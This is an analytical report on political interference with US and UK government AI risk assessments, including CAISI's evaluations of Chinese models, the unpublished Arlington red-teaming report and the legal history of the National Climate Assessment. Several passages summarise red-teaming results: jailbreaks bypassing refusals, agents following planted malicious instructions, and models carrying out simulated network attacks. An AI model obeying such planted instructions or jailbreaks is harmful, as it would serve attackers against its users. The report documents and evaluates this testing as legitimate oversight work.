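# Protecting government AI risk assessments from political editing and suppression

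## What official AI risk assessments are and how a report gets changed

An official AI risk assessment is a report that a government body writes or commissions on what an AI model can do, how it behaves or what harm it could cause. Britain and the United States set up offices for this work in 2023, and Canada, France, India, Japan and others have since formed similar bodies. Their staff test models for skills that people could misuse, such as breaking into computer networks or explaining how to make a biological weapon, and check how easily a user can get a model to break its safety rules.

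A bad finding in an AI risk assessment may hurt a company that ministers want to help, or make a policy of light regulation look careless. Officials have had similar motives to interfere with reports on climate, health and the environment, and for decades some of them have altered, delayed or hidden such reports. AI assessments are only three years old, so most of the evidence about which protections work comes from those older cases.

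### The two offices

The American office is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a measurement laboratory inside the Commerce Department. It opened as the AI Safety Institute and became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, or CAISI, in June 2025. In autumn 2026 it became CAISSI, short for the name on its web page, the *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence*. Its 2025 and 2026 reports use the name CAISI. Its job is to make voluntary testing agreements with developers, lead unclassified tests of abilities that may threaten national security, and assess the systems of foreign rivals.

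CAISI's budget is very small for that job. Congress gives it $10 million a year. IFP, a Washington think tank, estimates its 2026 funding at about $15 million by including half of a two-year $10 million loan from a federal technology fund. IFP also estimates that everything the administration has asked of CAISI would cost $84 million.

The British counterpart, the AI Security Institute (UK AISI), sits in the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT). UK AISI gives its budget as £66 million a year, or roughly $88 million. HM Treasury, the finance ministry, announced a further £120 million in October 2026 (*Chancellor unveils Britain’s ambitious plan for AI*, 2026). The institute has more than 100 technical staff and had tested over 30 advanced models by spring 2026, according to DSIT (2026).

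Despite its funding, UK AISI is not formally independent. DSIT's annual report names two parts of the department that are "functionally independent" of it, the Government Office for Science and a council on regulation, but does not include UK AISI. The institute's chief technology officer, Jade Leung, has also served as the prime minister's AI adviser. That helps the institute get heard, but it also puts it close to people who might prefer a different finding.

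### What a report contains

CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (July 2026) is a good example of an official assessment. GLM-5.2, made by the Chinese company Z.ai, is an open-weight model, meaning that anyone can download and run it. CAISI tested it on benchmarks, or standard sets of tasks, in hacking, software, science and mathematics. One of them, ExploitBench, uses 41 real flaws in the software that runs JavaScript in the Chrome browser. For each flaw, the model gets a vulnerable copy of the software and the patch that fixes it, and has to build the most powerful attack it can. GLM-5.2 scored 21.4, give or take 0.9. Two American models, Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5, scored 38.1 and 40.7, and Anthropic's Mythos Preview scored 57.2.

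In CAISI's tests, GLM-5.2 refused most openly malicious hacking requests, but it never refused in ten exploit-building tasks without an obviously criminal framing. It also answered sensitive biology questions more often than the American models did. CAISI compared its results with the claims of the developer, Z.ai, which had placed its model between Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8 for coding. CAISI found the model well below the older Opus 4.6 on a software test that CAISI had written and kept private.

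CAISI summarized these results in words. It judged that GLM-5.2 was "probably" the most capable open-weight model at its release and that its performance on safeguards and security was "mixed". An official could make the report more favorable or more critical without changing any score, for example by deleting the sentence about the ten tasks or changing "mixed" to "adequate".

A report's caveats matter as much as its findings. In July 2026 the two offices jointly tested Kimi K3, another Chinese model, on a simulated 32-step attack against a company network. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reports that the model reached step 17 on average, against 28.5 for the best American models, and finished the whole attack once in ten tries. The testers added that their network had no defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms. An editor could make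 the model look harmless by cutting the one success, or more dangerous than the test showed by cutting the caveat.

### How a US report is cleared

Clearance is the chain of approvals a government report passes through before release. In a US agency, the authors usually send their draft to colleagues for technical review, then to the head of their office, then to the head of the bureau. Most of these reviewers are career civil servants, who keep their jobs when the government changes. Above the bureau, the draft may go to the department's lawyers, its press office and the secretary's staff, and, if it touches the president's programme or the work of other agencies, to offices in the White House. Most reviewers at this level are political appointees, whom the elected government chooses and can usually dismiss. Any of them can ask for changes or simply not reply. Not replying stops a report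 as well as a refusal does and leaves less of a record.

At CAISI, one person now approves a draft at two of these levels, because the head of NIST, whom the president appoints, is also the center's acting director. According to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), two former officials told the Associated Press that the White House had recently asked CAISI's staff to report informally to one of its offices. Some critics fear that findings will be muted to please the industry, while others think that closeness to the president could bring the center prominence and money. Both could happen, but informal contact lets a political view reach staff before there is a draft against which later changes could be checked.

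Outsiders can see little of the clearance process. CAISI (2026) said it completed the GLM-5.2 assessment on 8 July and released it on 17 July. The report is dated 8 July, yet it gives Z.ai's stock-market value "as of July 17, 2026". Either one of the dates is a typo or someone updated the text after its official completion. The figure is trivial and nothing suggests interference, but readers can't tell from the cover whether anything else changed in those nine days.

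### Ten forms of interference

Political interference means changing, delaying, withholding or withdrawing a report's findings for reasons other than accuracy, lawful secrecy or quality. It takes at least ten forms. Several of the examples concern the National Climate Assessment (NCA), a report on climate change in the United States that a 1990 law requires at least every four years.

- Editing the text: a White House official under George W. Bush reworded climate reports to make the science look less certain, and in 2010 White House staff under Barack Obama rearranged a summary on offshore drilling in a way that implied outside engineers had endorsed a moratorium.
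- Cutting the scope: in 2019 the director of the US Geological Survey told its scientists to project climate effects only as far as 2040.
- Delay: Boris Johnson's government did not clear a parliamentary committee's report on Russian interference before the election of December 2019, and it came out the following July.
- Release on a day when few will notice: the first Trump administration published half of the fourth NCA on the day after Thanksgiving in 2018.
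- Replacing the authors: in April 2025 the second Trump administration dismissed the nearly 400 people working on the sixth NCA. A year later the White House removed CAISI's new head, Collin Burns, four days into the job, according to Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need*.
- Withholding: in June 2026 the administration told CAISI to stop publishing its model reviews, though the two reports on Chinese models described above still came out in July.
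- Classifying: Reuters reported in March 2020 that the White House had made health officials treat coronavirus meetings as secret, which shut out experts who lacked permission to attend.
- Withdrawal: in 2025 the administration took down the website that held all the earlier NCAs.
- Amendment after publication: in November 2025 Health Secretary Robert F. Kennedy Jr. had a government web page rewritten so that it no longer plainly rejected a link between vaccines and autism.
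- Self-censorship by staff: NPR found in 2017 that scientists were leaving the words "climate change" out of their grant summaries.

Some of these are easy to spot, such as a missing website. Self-censorship is the hardest to spot, because nobody gives an order and no earlier draft exists. Amendment lies in between. The Kimi K3 page is marked "Updated August 12, 2026" with no explanation of what changed. It also lists GLM-5.2's ExploitBench score as 24%, where CAISI had reported 21.4% earlier in July. A rerun with different settings could well explain the difference, since CAISI noted that GLM-5.2's mathematics scores were 5 to 10% lower without a prompt that Z.ai supplied. But unless somebody records the reason, outsiders can't tell an honest rerun from a quiet adjustment.

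### Where legitimate review ends

Elected officials have several legitimate roles in these reports. They may set policy, which includes deciding what to test and declining to act on a finding. They may check quality and send a draft back because the sample is too small or the conclusion goes further than the data support. They may also protect secrets and disagree with a report in public. Three days after the release of the fourth National Climate Assessment, Donald Trump told reporters "I don't believe it", and the text stayed as written. His remark was not interference, though the choice of release date was open to objection.

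As a rough rule, officials may change what the government does about a finding but not what the testers found. The rule is harder to apply to objections about quality, because a good reviewer and an official facing an election may both say that a report "needs more work". It helps if the reviewer gives written reasons that concern the evidence and the authors can respond.

Classified assessments are harder cases. Executive Order 14409, which Trump signed on 2 June 2026, tells the Treasury and two security agencies to build a classified process for measuring the hacking abilities of AI models. Models above a certain threshold become "covered frontier models", and the director of the National Security Agency decides when developers and researchers may see the assessments. In a letter about both the order and the halt at CAISI, Republican senator Ted Budd agreed with the security aim and asked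 the White House to let CAISI publish "to the extent possible" (Office of Senator Budd, 2026). That seems the right request. A step-by-step account of how a model broke into a browser would help criminals, which is a good reason to keep it secret. But CAISI's published reports contain scores, refusal rates and comparisons, with no working attacks, so security is a much better reason to withhold part of such a report than all of it.

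The British case involves no order to withhold findings. UK AISI keeps much of its research private and shares it only with certain agencies and companies, according to The New York Times' *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026). Its testers recently got a chatbot to give a recipe for anthrax, and the newspaper agreed not to name the system. Security researchers consider it good practice to withhold a weakness until the company has fixed it. Withholding it after that because the institute needs the company's goodwill for the next test would be self-censorship, though outside readers see no disclosure in either case.

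### The four questions

A safeguard can do several different things, and people tend to praise or dismiss one after looking at whichever thing it happened to do. Four questions keep them apart:

1. Did it prevent the interference?
2. Did it bring the interference to light?
3. Did it get the report restored?
4. Did it bring consequences for those responsible?

Every safeguard below is judged by these questions, which often have different answers. For example, a leak may expose an edit, but the altered text may stay in force and the official who altered it may keep their job.

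### Why AI reports are harder to protect than climate reports

An NCA has had hundreds of authors across agencies and universities, which makes it hard to silence them all, but CAISI depends on a few people with rare skills. Removing its head can change its direction, and a staff member who complained would be easy to identify.

The tests also depend on permission. Climate scientists can take measurements without a company's consent, but *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026) points out that UK AISI has no legal power to make a developer hand over a model. In September 2026 the White House asked OpenAI and Anthropic to keep new models from the British testers until US officials had tested them. A senior official said this was "Because they're American companies" and spoke of securing US systems first. *White House wants US review before UK AI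 Security Institute tests* (Stan, 2026) reports that Anthropic had already withheld its Mythos 5.1 model. The White House had reportedly reversed itself by 11 October, according to *UK to call for AI security as White House reverses ban* (Butcher, 2026). Whatever the motive, a government that can block access to models doesn't need to edit an unwelcome report, because the report is never written and there is no draft to leak.

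An official who wants a finding cut can also cite a company's trade secrets, sometimes with good reason. UK AISI's researchers do not learn how companies train their top models, and IFP's analysts note that competition keeps much knowledge of AI abilities secret.

Delay also does far more damage to AI assessments than to climate assessments. An NCA that arrives a year late still describes the climate. GLM-5.2 came out on 16 June 2026, and CAISI published its assessment of the model on 17 July. Kimi K3, which beat GLM-5.2 on the offices' hacking tests, had come out the day before. The nine days between the assessment's completion and its release, which would count as quick in most of government, were enough for a rival to overtake the model. Tests also go out of date. In a public contest, over 400 people made more than 250,000 attempts to hijack 13 leading models and succeeded at least once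 against every model. CAISI's *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition* concludes that security testing is "a continuously moving target".

Finally, few outsiders can repeat the work. They could repeat some of it for GLM-5.2, since the model and several of the benchmarks are public. But CAISI's tests of agent hijacking and dangerous biology questions are private, and it measured the American models' abilities on versions with some safeguards switched off, which the public cannot get. *White House finalizes voluntary AI testing framework, keeps details under wraps* (Wang, 2026) reports that in August 2026 the White House announced a finished framework for testing advanced models but released neither the document nor the metrics. Outside checking is therefore weakest for reports on the leading American models, which a US government has most reason to care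 about.

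## What has happened to US AI assessments since 2024

The first doubtful case dates from the last months of the Biden administration, before the AI Safety Institute was renamed CAISI. Parts of the record since then rest on documents, such as CAISI's own reports and a senator's letter. Much of the rest comes from officials who spoke to reporters anonymously. They may well be right, but outsiders can't check what they said, so it matters which kind of evidence supports the account of each event.

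### The Arlington red-teaming report

In autumn 2024 NIST piloted Assessing Risks and Impacts of AI (ARIA) with Humane Intelligence, a nonprofit that organizes public tests of AI. The pilot included red-teaming, or attacking a system to find its weaknesses. *Ask What Your Country Can Do For You* (Kennedy, Patlak and colleagues, 2025) describes the setup. An online contest in September and October was open to any adult US resident, and 457 people entered. They tried to get a meal planner to give harmful advice, a travel adviser to make up facts, and a film and television guide to give away plots. The organizers then picked a team from the 30 best scorers for an event at a security conference in Arlington, Virginia, on 24–26 October.

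The red-teamers in Arlington tested real products from four companies that had applied to take part: Meta's Llama model, the AI platform Anote, Synthesia's video avatar generator, and a security system from Robust Intelligence, now part of Cisco. They had to make the products misbehave in six categories of risk from AI 600-1, NIST's own guide to generative AI, and judge whether the guide was useful for this kind of testing.

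According to The Decoder's *Political pressure reportedly kept a major AI vulnerability study under wraps*, the testers found 139 new ways around the products' safeguards. Llama explained how to join terrorist groups when asked in Russian, Marathi, Telugu or Gujarati. Other products revealed personal data or offered guidance for cyberattacks. The testers also found some of NIST's categories too vague to be useful.

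The red-teamers wrote a report, but it was never published. One of them, a humanities PhD, confirmed this in the blog post *unofficial publication* (2025), which gives the date as January 2025 and draws no explicit conclusions. The public learned of the story only in August 2025, when the magazine WIRED reported it.

Several people familiar with the matter told WIRED that officials had held the report back to avoid a conflict with the incoming Trump administration. One anonymous participant blamed hostility to anything related to diversity. Another theory was that the government's interest had shifted to AI-enabled weapons of mass destruction. A former NIST employee said that publishing such studies had been "very difficult" even under Biden, and compared the situation to the suppression of research on climate change and tobacco. The Commerce Department and NIST declined to comment.

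If the insiders are right that the concern was about the "incoming" administration, the people who held the report back were still serving under Biden and guessing at what his successor would dislike. That is closer to self-censorship than to an order from above, although the new administration could have released the report at any time after 20 January and apparently chose not to. The remark about the Biden years also suggests that NIST or the Commerce Department was reluctant to publish for reasons that had little to do with party.

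There are more ordinary explanations too. The companies had volunteered their products and sent people to watch, and some may not have wanted the results published. NIST also had a reason to hesitate, because the testers had found fault with its guide. None of the insiders gave these reasons, but nobody has ruled them out.

Even the government's role in the Arlington event is oddly hard to document. Kennedy and colleagues call the American partner "undisclosed", but name the Singapore regulator that worked with Humane Intelligence on a similar exercise. Yet the American partner's identity was hardly a secret at the event. In an earlier post, *Red Teaming 2*, the same red-teamer recalls talking there with staff from NIST, the federal cybersecurity agency and the White House science office.

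The new administration's AI Action Plan, published in July 2025, calls for the kind of red-teaming that the Arlington team had done. As The Decoder notes, the plan also instructs NIST to remove terms such as "misinformation", "diversity, equity, and inclusion" and "climate change" from its risk framework. This instruction is written and public, unlike the reasons for withholding the report.

### What NIST published about the pilot

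In November 2025 NIST published a report on the ARIA pilot, but it is separate from the missing report and covers at most the earlier, online part of the work. *Assessing Risks and Impacts of AI (ARIA)* (Amironesei, Godil and colleagues, 2025) describes seven applications from five organizations and three test scenarios called TV Spoilers, Meal Planner and Pathfinder. The scenarios are those of the online contest, but the number of systems does not clearly match, since Kennedy and colleagues count three language models in the contest.

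The scenarios were harmless stand-ins. In the full text (NIST 2025, AI 700-2), a plot spoiler represents private or dangerous information, and a made-up travel route represents any false statement a model makes with confidence. The red-teamers' instructions give the example of getting the application to suggest driving from San Diego to Honolulu. NIST's annotators reviewed 508 conversations between testers and applications. In the calibrated set of judgments, they found that an application had broken its rules in 49 of 267 cases (18%).

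The published report is useful work on how to measure an AI system, but it doesn't replace the Arlington team's findings. Its results tables label the applications A, B and C, so a reader can't tell whose product failed. The reported failures concern television plots and recipes. The conclusion, glossary and appendices do not mention Arlington or the 139 methods. A customer of one of the four companies would learn nothing from the report about the weaknesses the testers found in that company's product.

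The ARIA program has continued to publish methods since then. NIST released a manual for planning such evaluations on 18 September 2026, three months after the administration reportedly told CAISI to stop its public reports. NIST seems able to publish guidance on how to test without much trouble, while findings about particular products seem to be the sensitive part.

### CAISI's reports on Chinese models

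CAISI did publish findings about named products, nearly all of them Chinese. On 30 September 2025 it published an evaluation of DeepSeek, the Chinese developer whose R1 model had become very popular early that year. CAISI compared three DeepSeek models with four American ones on 19 benchmarks. According to NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks*, the best American model solved over 20% more of the software and hacking tasks than the best DeepSeek model. One American model cost 35% less, on average, for similar performance.

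The largest gaps were in security. CAISI tested agents, which are programs that use a model to carry out tasks, by planting malicious instructions in the material they worked on. Agents built on DeepSeek's most secure model were 12 times as likely to follow those instructions as agents built on American models. With a common jailbreak, a trick for getting past a model's refusals, the same DeepSeek model answered 94% of openly malicious requests, compared with 8% for the American models. DeepSeek's models also repeated four times as many misleading Chinese Communist Party narratives as the American models did.

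In the agency's press release, a statement by the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, appeared between a short summary of the results and the detailed findings. He called relying on foreign AI "dangerous and shortsighted" and said that "American AI dominates". He is entitled to say so, and the measurements support him on performance, but a hurried reader could easily mistake his policy conclusion for one the testers had reached.

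CAISI followed this with an evaluation of the Chinese model Kimi K2 Thinking, which it judged the most capable Chinese model at its release in November 2025. On 1 May 2026, it published its evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro. This report shows how much results can depend on the choice of tests. DeepSeek reported that V4 was level with Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, American models about two months old. CAISI (2026) found it level with GPT-5, which was about eight months old.

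CAISI got its figure by combining the results of 35 models on 16 benchmarks with a method from exam design called item response theory. The method treats each model as a student and each task as an exam question. The chance that a model solves a task depends only on the model's ability minus the task's difficulty:

p = 1 / (1 + e^−(ability − difficulty))

CAISI then estimated the model abilities and task difficulties that together best fitted all the results. On its scale, a 200-point lead triples the odds of solving a task. V4 scored 800, Opus 4.6 scored 999 and GPT-5.5, the best model in the comparison, scored 1,260. So GPT-5.5's odds of solving a given task were about 13 times V4's.

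Someone who wanted a bigger or smaller gap could try to get one by changing the benchmarks or their weights. On GPQA-Diamond, a set of hard science questions, V4 scored 90% and Opus 4.6 scored 91%. On PortBench, CAISI's private software test, V4 scored 44% and Opus 4.6 scored 60%. CAISI guarded against this kind of manipulation by committing to its benchmarks before it saw the results and by weighting the five subjects equally. This protects the finding from the testers' own bias and from a superior who later wants a different mix.

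The V4 report also contains a result that didn't fit the secretary's message. V4 was cheaper than GPT-5.4 mini, the closest American equivalent, on five of seven benchmarks, ranging from 53% cheaper to 41% more expensive. The September 2025 comparison, which used different models, had favored the American model on cost. The V4 result proves little about how free CAISI was in general, but someone editing the reports to flatter American companies would have had good reason to cut it.

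### How American models appear

CAISI has not published its work on American models as it has its work on Chinese ones. In late 2024, when it was still called the AI Safety Institute, it and its British counterpart published joint tests of unreleased models, including OpenAI's o1. Since it was renamed in June 2025, it has published six evaluations of Chinese models. As of early December 2026, NIST's online list of the center's output included no separate evaluation of an American model. The closest entry was a notice about the center's collaboration with leading American developers. The list also lacks the Kimi K2 Thinking evaluation, so a missing entry is weak evidence by itself.

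The official reason for the difference is that the Action Plan tells CAISI to assess both American and foreign systems, but the instruction to publish, as NIST describes it, concerns frontier models from China. There is probably also a practical reason. CAISI can download and test an open-weight Chinese model without asking anyone, but it gets early access to American models through voluntary agreements, and a company that disliked having its results published could decline the next agreement.

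Results for American models are still published, but for comparison with Chinese ones, which can put the emphasis in a strange place. In their joint test of Kimi K3 in July 2026, UK AISI and CAISI report at length that the Chinese model completed a simulated attack on a company network once in ten tries. Further down, they mention that four publicly released closed-weight models, which they don't name, had also done it, and that the best two succeeded six and seven times in ten. The same page gives the results for arbitrary code execution, the most serious outcome of an attack on software, which lets the attacker run any program on the target. Kimi K3 achieved it on none of 41 flaws, while the most capable models averaged 20.

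Readers worried about what AI can do to a company network would surely most want to know about the models that succeed seven times in ten. That success rate has been published, but without a separate report, a headline or the name of any company. This falls short of suppression, but it means the public record consistently shows Chinese models as weak partly because CAISI publishes a separate report only when the model is Chinese.

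### The June 2026 halt

In May 2026 the center's role seemed to be growing. Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026) describes new agreements for CAISI to test models from Google, Microsoft and xAI before release, and renegotiated agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI. Later that month the Commerce Department took down the part of its website describing the agreements with the three new companies. According to Transformer, it gave no explanation.

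The Wall Street Journal reported on Tuesday, 9 June, that administration officials had directed CAISI to pause its public reports on AI models while the government put a new executive order into effect. Trump had signed the order, which set up a classified process for measuring models' hacking abilities, a week earlier. Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*, which relays the Journal's story, attributes it to unnamed sources. Hsiao (2026), in *Trump administration reportedly halts public AI capability reports amid national security push*, gave much the same account the next day, also citing unnamed people. Apparently nobody has published the instruction or named the officials who gave it.

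The security reason has some merit, because until the agencies had settled which models counted as having dangerous hacking abilities, nobody could be sure which of CAISI's results belonged in the classified process. A short pause would avoid publishing something in June that the government classified in August. Security is a weaker reason for stopping every report.

A dispute over control of AI testing may explain the halt as well as security does. Gizmodo describes a fight inside the White House over who should review the most powerful models and how much of the work the public should see. Axios' *Inside the White House's AI power center* (2026) reports a clash between the national cyber director, Sean Cairncross, and the treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, whose department the order had put in charge of part of the new process. The chief of staff, Susie Wiles, who had rarely dealt with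 AI policy, had taken up Bessent's worry about what Anthropic's Mythos model could do to banks. Several powerful officials were competing over AI testing that month, and CAISI, with a small budget and a low position in the Commerce Department, was poorly placed to resist any of them. None of this shows that anyone silenced CAISI to win an argument.

Senator Budd's letter is the best public document on the halt, though even he referred to "reports" that it had happened. He sent it on 26 June to Cairncross and to Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, and copied in Bessent, Lutnick, Wiles and the head of the National Security Agency. His choice of addressees suggests he thought they could reverse the decision, though they may not have made it.

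Budd asked for publication where possible and gave a reason that an administration intent on beating China might accept. The text from Senator Budd's office praises CAISI for publicly comparing Chinese models with American ones, and for finding security flaws in DeepSeek's models so that businesses could avoid them. His examples were the DeepSeek reports of September 2025 and May 2026. He also argued that open findings help outside researchers and companies, and that CAISI and the National Security Agency should work together. His arguments make a good case for publishing reports on Chinese models, but only the point about open findings supports publishing what CAISI learns about American ones.

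### What came out after the halt

CAISI released its assessment of GLM-5.2 on 17 July, 38 days after the Journal's story. The joint test of Kimi K3 followed on 23 July, and an evaluation of GLM-5.3, a model Z.ai released on 14 August, followed later in the summer. So the pause was either brief or never covered Chinese models. CAISI finished the GLM-5.2 assessment on 8 July, three weeks after the model came out, so its staff were preparing a public report while the pause was supposedly in force.

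These reports also weaken the security argument for the halt. The GLM-5.2 assessment gives hacking scores for three leading American models. If the government feared that such scores would help an enemy, either it had changed its mind by July or it had never meant to keep them secret.

The press has continued to describe the halt as complete. In November the Associated Press wrote that CAISI "has stopped publishing its research", but NIST's own list shows that it has not. The AP may have meant only that CAISI publishes nothing about the safety of American models. If so, the halt changed less than the coverage implied, because CAISI had published no separate report on an American model in the year before the halt either.

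It would also have been very hard for outsiders to notice. CAISI had published nothing on a specific model between the Kimi K2 Thinking evaluation and May 2026, so a June without reports would have looked normal. If no one had talked to the Journal, the only sign might have been that no reports appeared, and nobody was expecting any.

In August, members of Congress started asking why the reports on how safely certain AI systems performed had stopped, according to an Associated Press story carried by ABC News. The story doesn't name the members or mention an answer. By then, OpenAI had urged policymakers to give CAISI more money and support, which shows that the companies it tests don't always want it weak.

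Since the GLM-5.3 evaluation, the center's newest entries on NIST's list have been guidance documents. One sets out practices for handling incidents while developers train and test models. The other, a draft open for comment until 22 February 2027, covers measuring "uplift", or how much an AI system improves a person's ability to do something. Both titles use "super intelligence" or "SI", the president's preferred term, where NIST used to write "AI". The new label doesn't change any findings, but it shows how quickly a political preference can reach the titles of technical documents.

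### The informal line to the White House

Two former officials told the Associated Press that CAISI's staff now answer informally to a White House office. They asked for anonymity to protect people still working there. PBS News' *AP sources* (2026), which does not identify the office, carries the same wire story as ABC News, so the two count as one account. The White House did not respond to specific questions about the center. Its statement instead mentioned Trump's new Super Intelligence Force and a report on AI risks that he had commissioned from his Council of Advisors on Science and Technology, whose members include David Sacks, formerly one of his main advisers on AI.

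Critics of the arrangement fear that findings will be muted and that the White House could politicize decisions about cybersecurity and biological weapons. Caroline Siegel Singh of the Federation of American Scientists, a policy research group, said more generally that she hoped such institutions would have nonpartisan or bipartisan experts, because the institutions have so much power to improve or worsen people's lives.

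The case for bringing CAISI closer to the White House is usually underrated. CAISI has an eighth of its British counterpart's budget, no permanent head since its last director resigned, and no power to make anyone act on its findings. A finding that goes straight to the president's staff may change a decision within days, while one that needs clearance from Commerce Department officials might wait for weeks. Being closer could also make the center harder to ignore when the White House writes its budget request. Formal distance did not protect CAISI much either. In June it was a division of NIST, several levels away from the president, and the administration still reportedly stopped its reports.

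Still, the arrangement offers influence without publication. Staff who write mainly for a White House office have less reason to press for a public version, and they may soften a finding before they write it down if they expect the office to dislike it. Funding is also uncertain because Congress sets the budget.

### Which of these events count as interference

The table sets each event beside the form of interference it most resembles.

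| Event | Form it resembles | What the evidence supports |
|---|---|---|
| Arlington report unpublished, from January 2025 | Withholding, or self-censorship by staff | A participant confirms that it never appeared. The political motive rests on unnamed insiders. |
| Order to remove terms from NIST's risk framework, July 2025 | Editing the text | The government gave the order openly in a policy document. It concerns guidance and changes no test result. |
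| Separate reports only on Chinese models, since June 2025 | Cutting the scope | The policy is public, and deciding what to test is a legitimate choice. |
| Page on testing agreements taken down, May 2026 | Withdrawal | The page described agreements and contained no findings. The lack of a reason is suspicious and no more. |
| Halt to public reports, June 2026 | Withholding | Unnamed sources report it and a senator took it seriously. Reports on Chinese models soon resumed. |
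| Informal line to the White House, autumn 2026 | None yet | Two unnamed former officials describe it. Nobody has pointed to a finding that it changed. |

The Arlington report is the most likely case of interference, because the document was finished, its content was not a military secret, and people inside the government gave a political reason for withholding it. Confirming this would require the emails in which somebody decided not to release it. They might show that an official was afraid to publish it, that a company's lawyer objected, or that a reviewer had real doubts about the method. Only the first would fit the definition of interference.

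The June halt is harder to judge because the reason given was secrecy, which can be legitimate. The judgment depends on whether CAISI holds finished reports on American models that it would otherwise have published. CAISI has agreements to test models from five American developers before release, so it very probably has results, but outsiders can't tell whether staff wrote them up for the public. A dated list of the titles of completed assessments would settle the matter without revealing any findings, but CAISI doesn't publish one.

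## Writing a legal duty to produce the report

No statute requires CAISI to publish assessments. It reports on Chinese models because the AI Action Plan instructs it to, and the administration can withdraw that instruction at any time. Congress could replace the instruction with a legal duty, as it did for climate assessments in 1990. The climate law has since faced a lawsuit, a president who rejected the assessment's findings, and the dismissal of a whole team of authors, so its history is good evidence of what such a duty secures.

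### What the 1990 law requires

The Global Change Research Act set up a program to coordinate climate research across federal agencies. A single sentence in Title 15 of the U.S. Code requires a White House council to "prepare and submit to the President and the Congress" the National Climate Assessment (NCA) "not less frequently than every 4 years". The assessment must interpret the program's findings and discuss their uncertainty. It must also analyze the effects of global change on eight subjects, including agriculture and human health, and project major trends for the next 25 to 100 years.

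That list of contents is useful. For example, in 2019 the director of the US Geological Survey set a cutoff of 2040, which was only 21 years away, so an NCA that kept to it would not have met the statute's requirements.

Congress did not specify in this clause who should write the assessment, how officials should choose the authors, which methods they should use, or what should happen if the report is late. It required officials to submit the report but not to publish it. It also did not require them to keep old reports available, so nothing in the clause stopped the administration from taking down the NCA website in 2025.

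Congress required more for the research plan, a separate document that guides the program. Officials must consult states, industry and environmental groups on the plan, publish a summary for at least 60 days of public comment, and have the National Research Council evaluate the science. The law requires none of this for the assessment. Recent NCAs did go through public comment and a review by the National Academies, according to the Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Global Change Research Program (USGCRP)* (2025), but only by custom.

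### The missed deadline and the 2007 court order

Presidents of both parties have missed the four-year deadline. According to Mother Jones, the Clinton administration did not produce a full assessment until 2000, ten years after the law passed. George W. Bush's administration did not deliver the next one, which was due in November 2004. Going by the Congressional Research Service's dates, only the first half of the fourth NCA, in 2017, clearly appeared within four years of its predecessor.

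In 2006 the Center for Biological Diversity, Greenpeace and Friends of the Earth sued the government. The government did not dispute the dates, but argued that the act gave officials discretion over how and when to report, and that 21 shorter reports would satisfy it. In *Center for Biological Diversity v. Brennan* (2007), Judge Saundra Brown Armstrong of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California held that Congress had left officials no choice about timing. She ordered them to produce the assessment by 31 May 2008, and the administration issued one at the end of that month, three and a half years late.

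The plaintiffs overstated their victory. The Center for Biological Diversity's *Court Rules Against Bush Administration in Global Warming Case* describes the ruling as a rebuke for "suppressing scientific reports". Judge Armstrong had found that the administration missed two deadlines, one for the assessment and one for the research plan, but she made no finding about motive.

The groups' claim over the assessment would probably have failed if Congress had not required public comment on a different document, the research plan. To sue in federal court, a plaintiff needs standing, which means showing that the defendant's conduct caused it a real injury. Armstrong found that the groups had no right to see the assessment, because the act requires it to go only to the president and Congress. But the public has a right to comment on the research plan, which guides the research that the assessment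 must interpret. By failing to revise the plan, officials had therefore denied the groups a say in the assessment. The groups also needed members with a personal stake, and offered, among others, a professor who studied and dived on Florida's coral reefs.

The program's own guidelines promised at least 45 days of public comment on each draft assessment. Armstrong accepted that the promise was clear, but she could not enforce it because the guidelines had never gone through formal rule-making. A publication policy that CAISI adopted for itself would have the same weakness.

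The groups could not have sued over a bad report either. Earlier courts had held that Congress must judge for itself whether a report it asked for is good enough, so Armstrong could act only because the government had produced nothing. She also refused to let Senator John Kerry and Representative Jay Inslee join the case, since individual members can't sue over an injury to Congress as a whole. She pointed out that they could hold hearings, issue subpoenas, use the budget or amend the act. She suggested amending it to let citizens sue to enforce it and to give the public an explicit right to the final documents. Congress has made neither change to the assessment clause.

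### The fourth and sixth assessments

The fourth NCA is the law's greatest apparent success, but the law alone can't explain why it survived. Officials completed and published the report under a president who did not believe it, though they released it on a day when few people were reading the news. The same law was in force in 2025, when the same president's administration stopped the sixth. The size of the fourth report's author team and its layers of outside review probably helped, as did the fact that nobody in the first term tried to replace the authors.

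In 2025 the administration stopped the work with little effort. Federal agencies spent about $4 billion on the program's research in 2023, but in 2022 the office that coordinated it had only three employees, on loan from agencies, and 25 contractors, supplied by a consultancy under a NASA contract. The administration reportedly canceled that contract in April 2025 and dismissed the nearly 400 authors later that month. Neither step broke the act, which doesn't guarantee staff or authors. A suit like the one in 2006 would have been premature, because the sixth NCA is not due until 2027. According to Eos, the news magazine of the American Geophysical Union, the report was originally scheduled for 2028, so it would have been late even if the authors had stayed.

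In December 2025 the administration invited a group of researchers known for doubting mainstream climate science to restart the sixth NCA. In 2026 it put Matthew Wielicki, a former University of Alabama geochemist, in charge of the program. Wielicki has called climate change an "imaginary problem", and in June he asked his followers on X what they wanted in the assessment. A White House spokesperson told Politico that the program had been "a vehicle for political agendas instead of sound science" and that the administration would make sure it "fulfills its legal mandate".

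The White House has a point about the law, since Biden administration officials picked the first authors and the act gives them no better claim to the job than their replacements. But the quoted statement gives no example of a political finding in an earlier NCA, and the new group has a poor record. Eos reports that several scientific reviews found the group's 2025 climate report for the Department of Energy misleading. The magazine's publisher is not neutral, since it is publishing its own collection of climate papers to fill the gap, but readers can check the reviews themselves.

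### What the law held

The National Nature Assessment shows what could have happened to the NCA without a statute. In 2022 Joe Biden issued an executive order telling the same program to assess the condition of the country's lands, waters and wildlife, but no law required the report. Trump revoked the order on his first day back in office, and work reportedly stopped shortly before the first draft was due. He could not abolish the NCA that way, and his administration now promises to deliver one. The law ensured that a report would be published eventually, but did not protect the choice of authors, the findings or the publication date.

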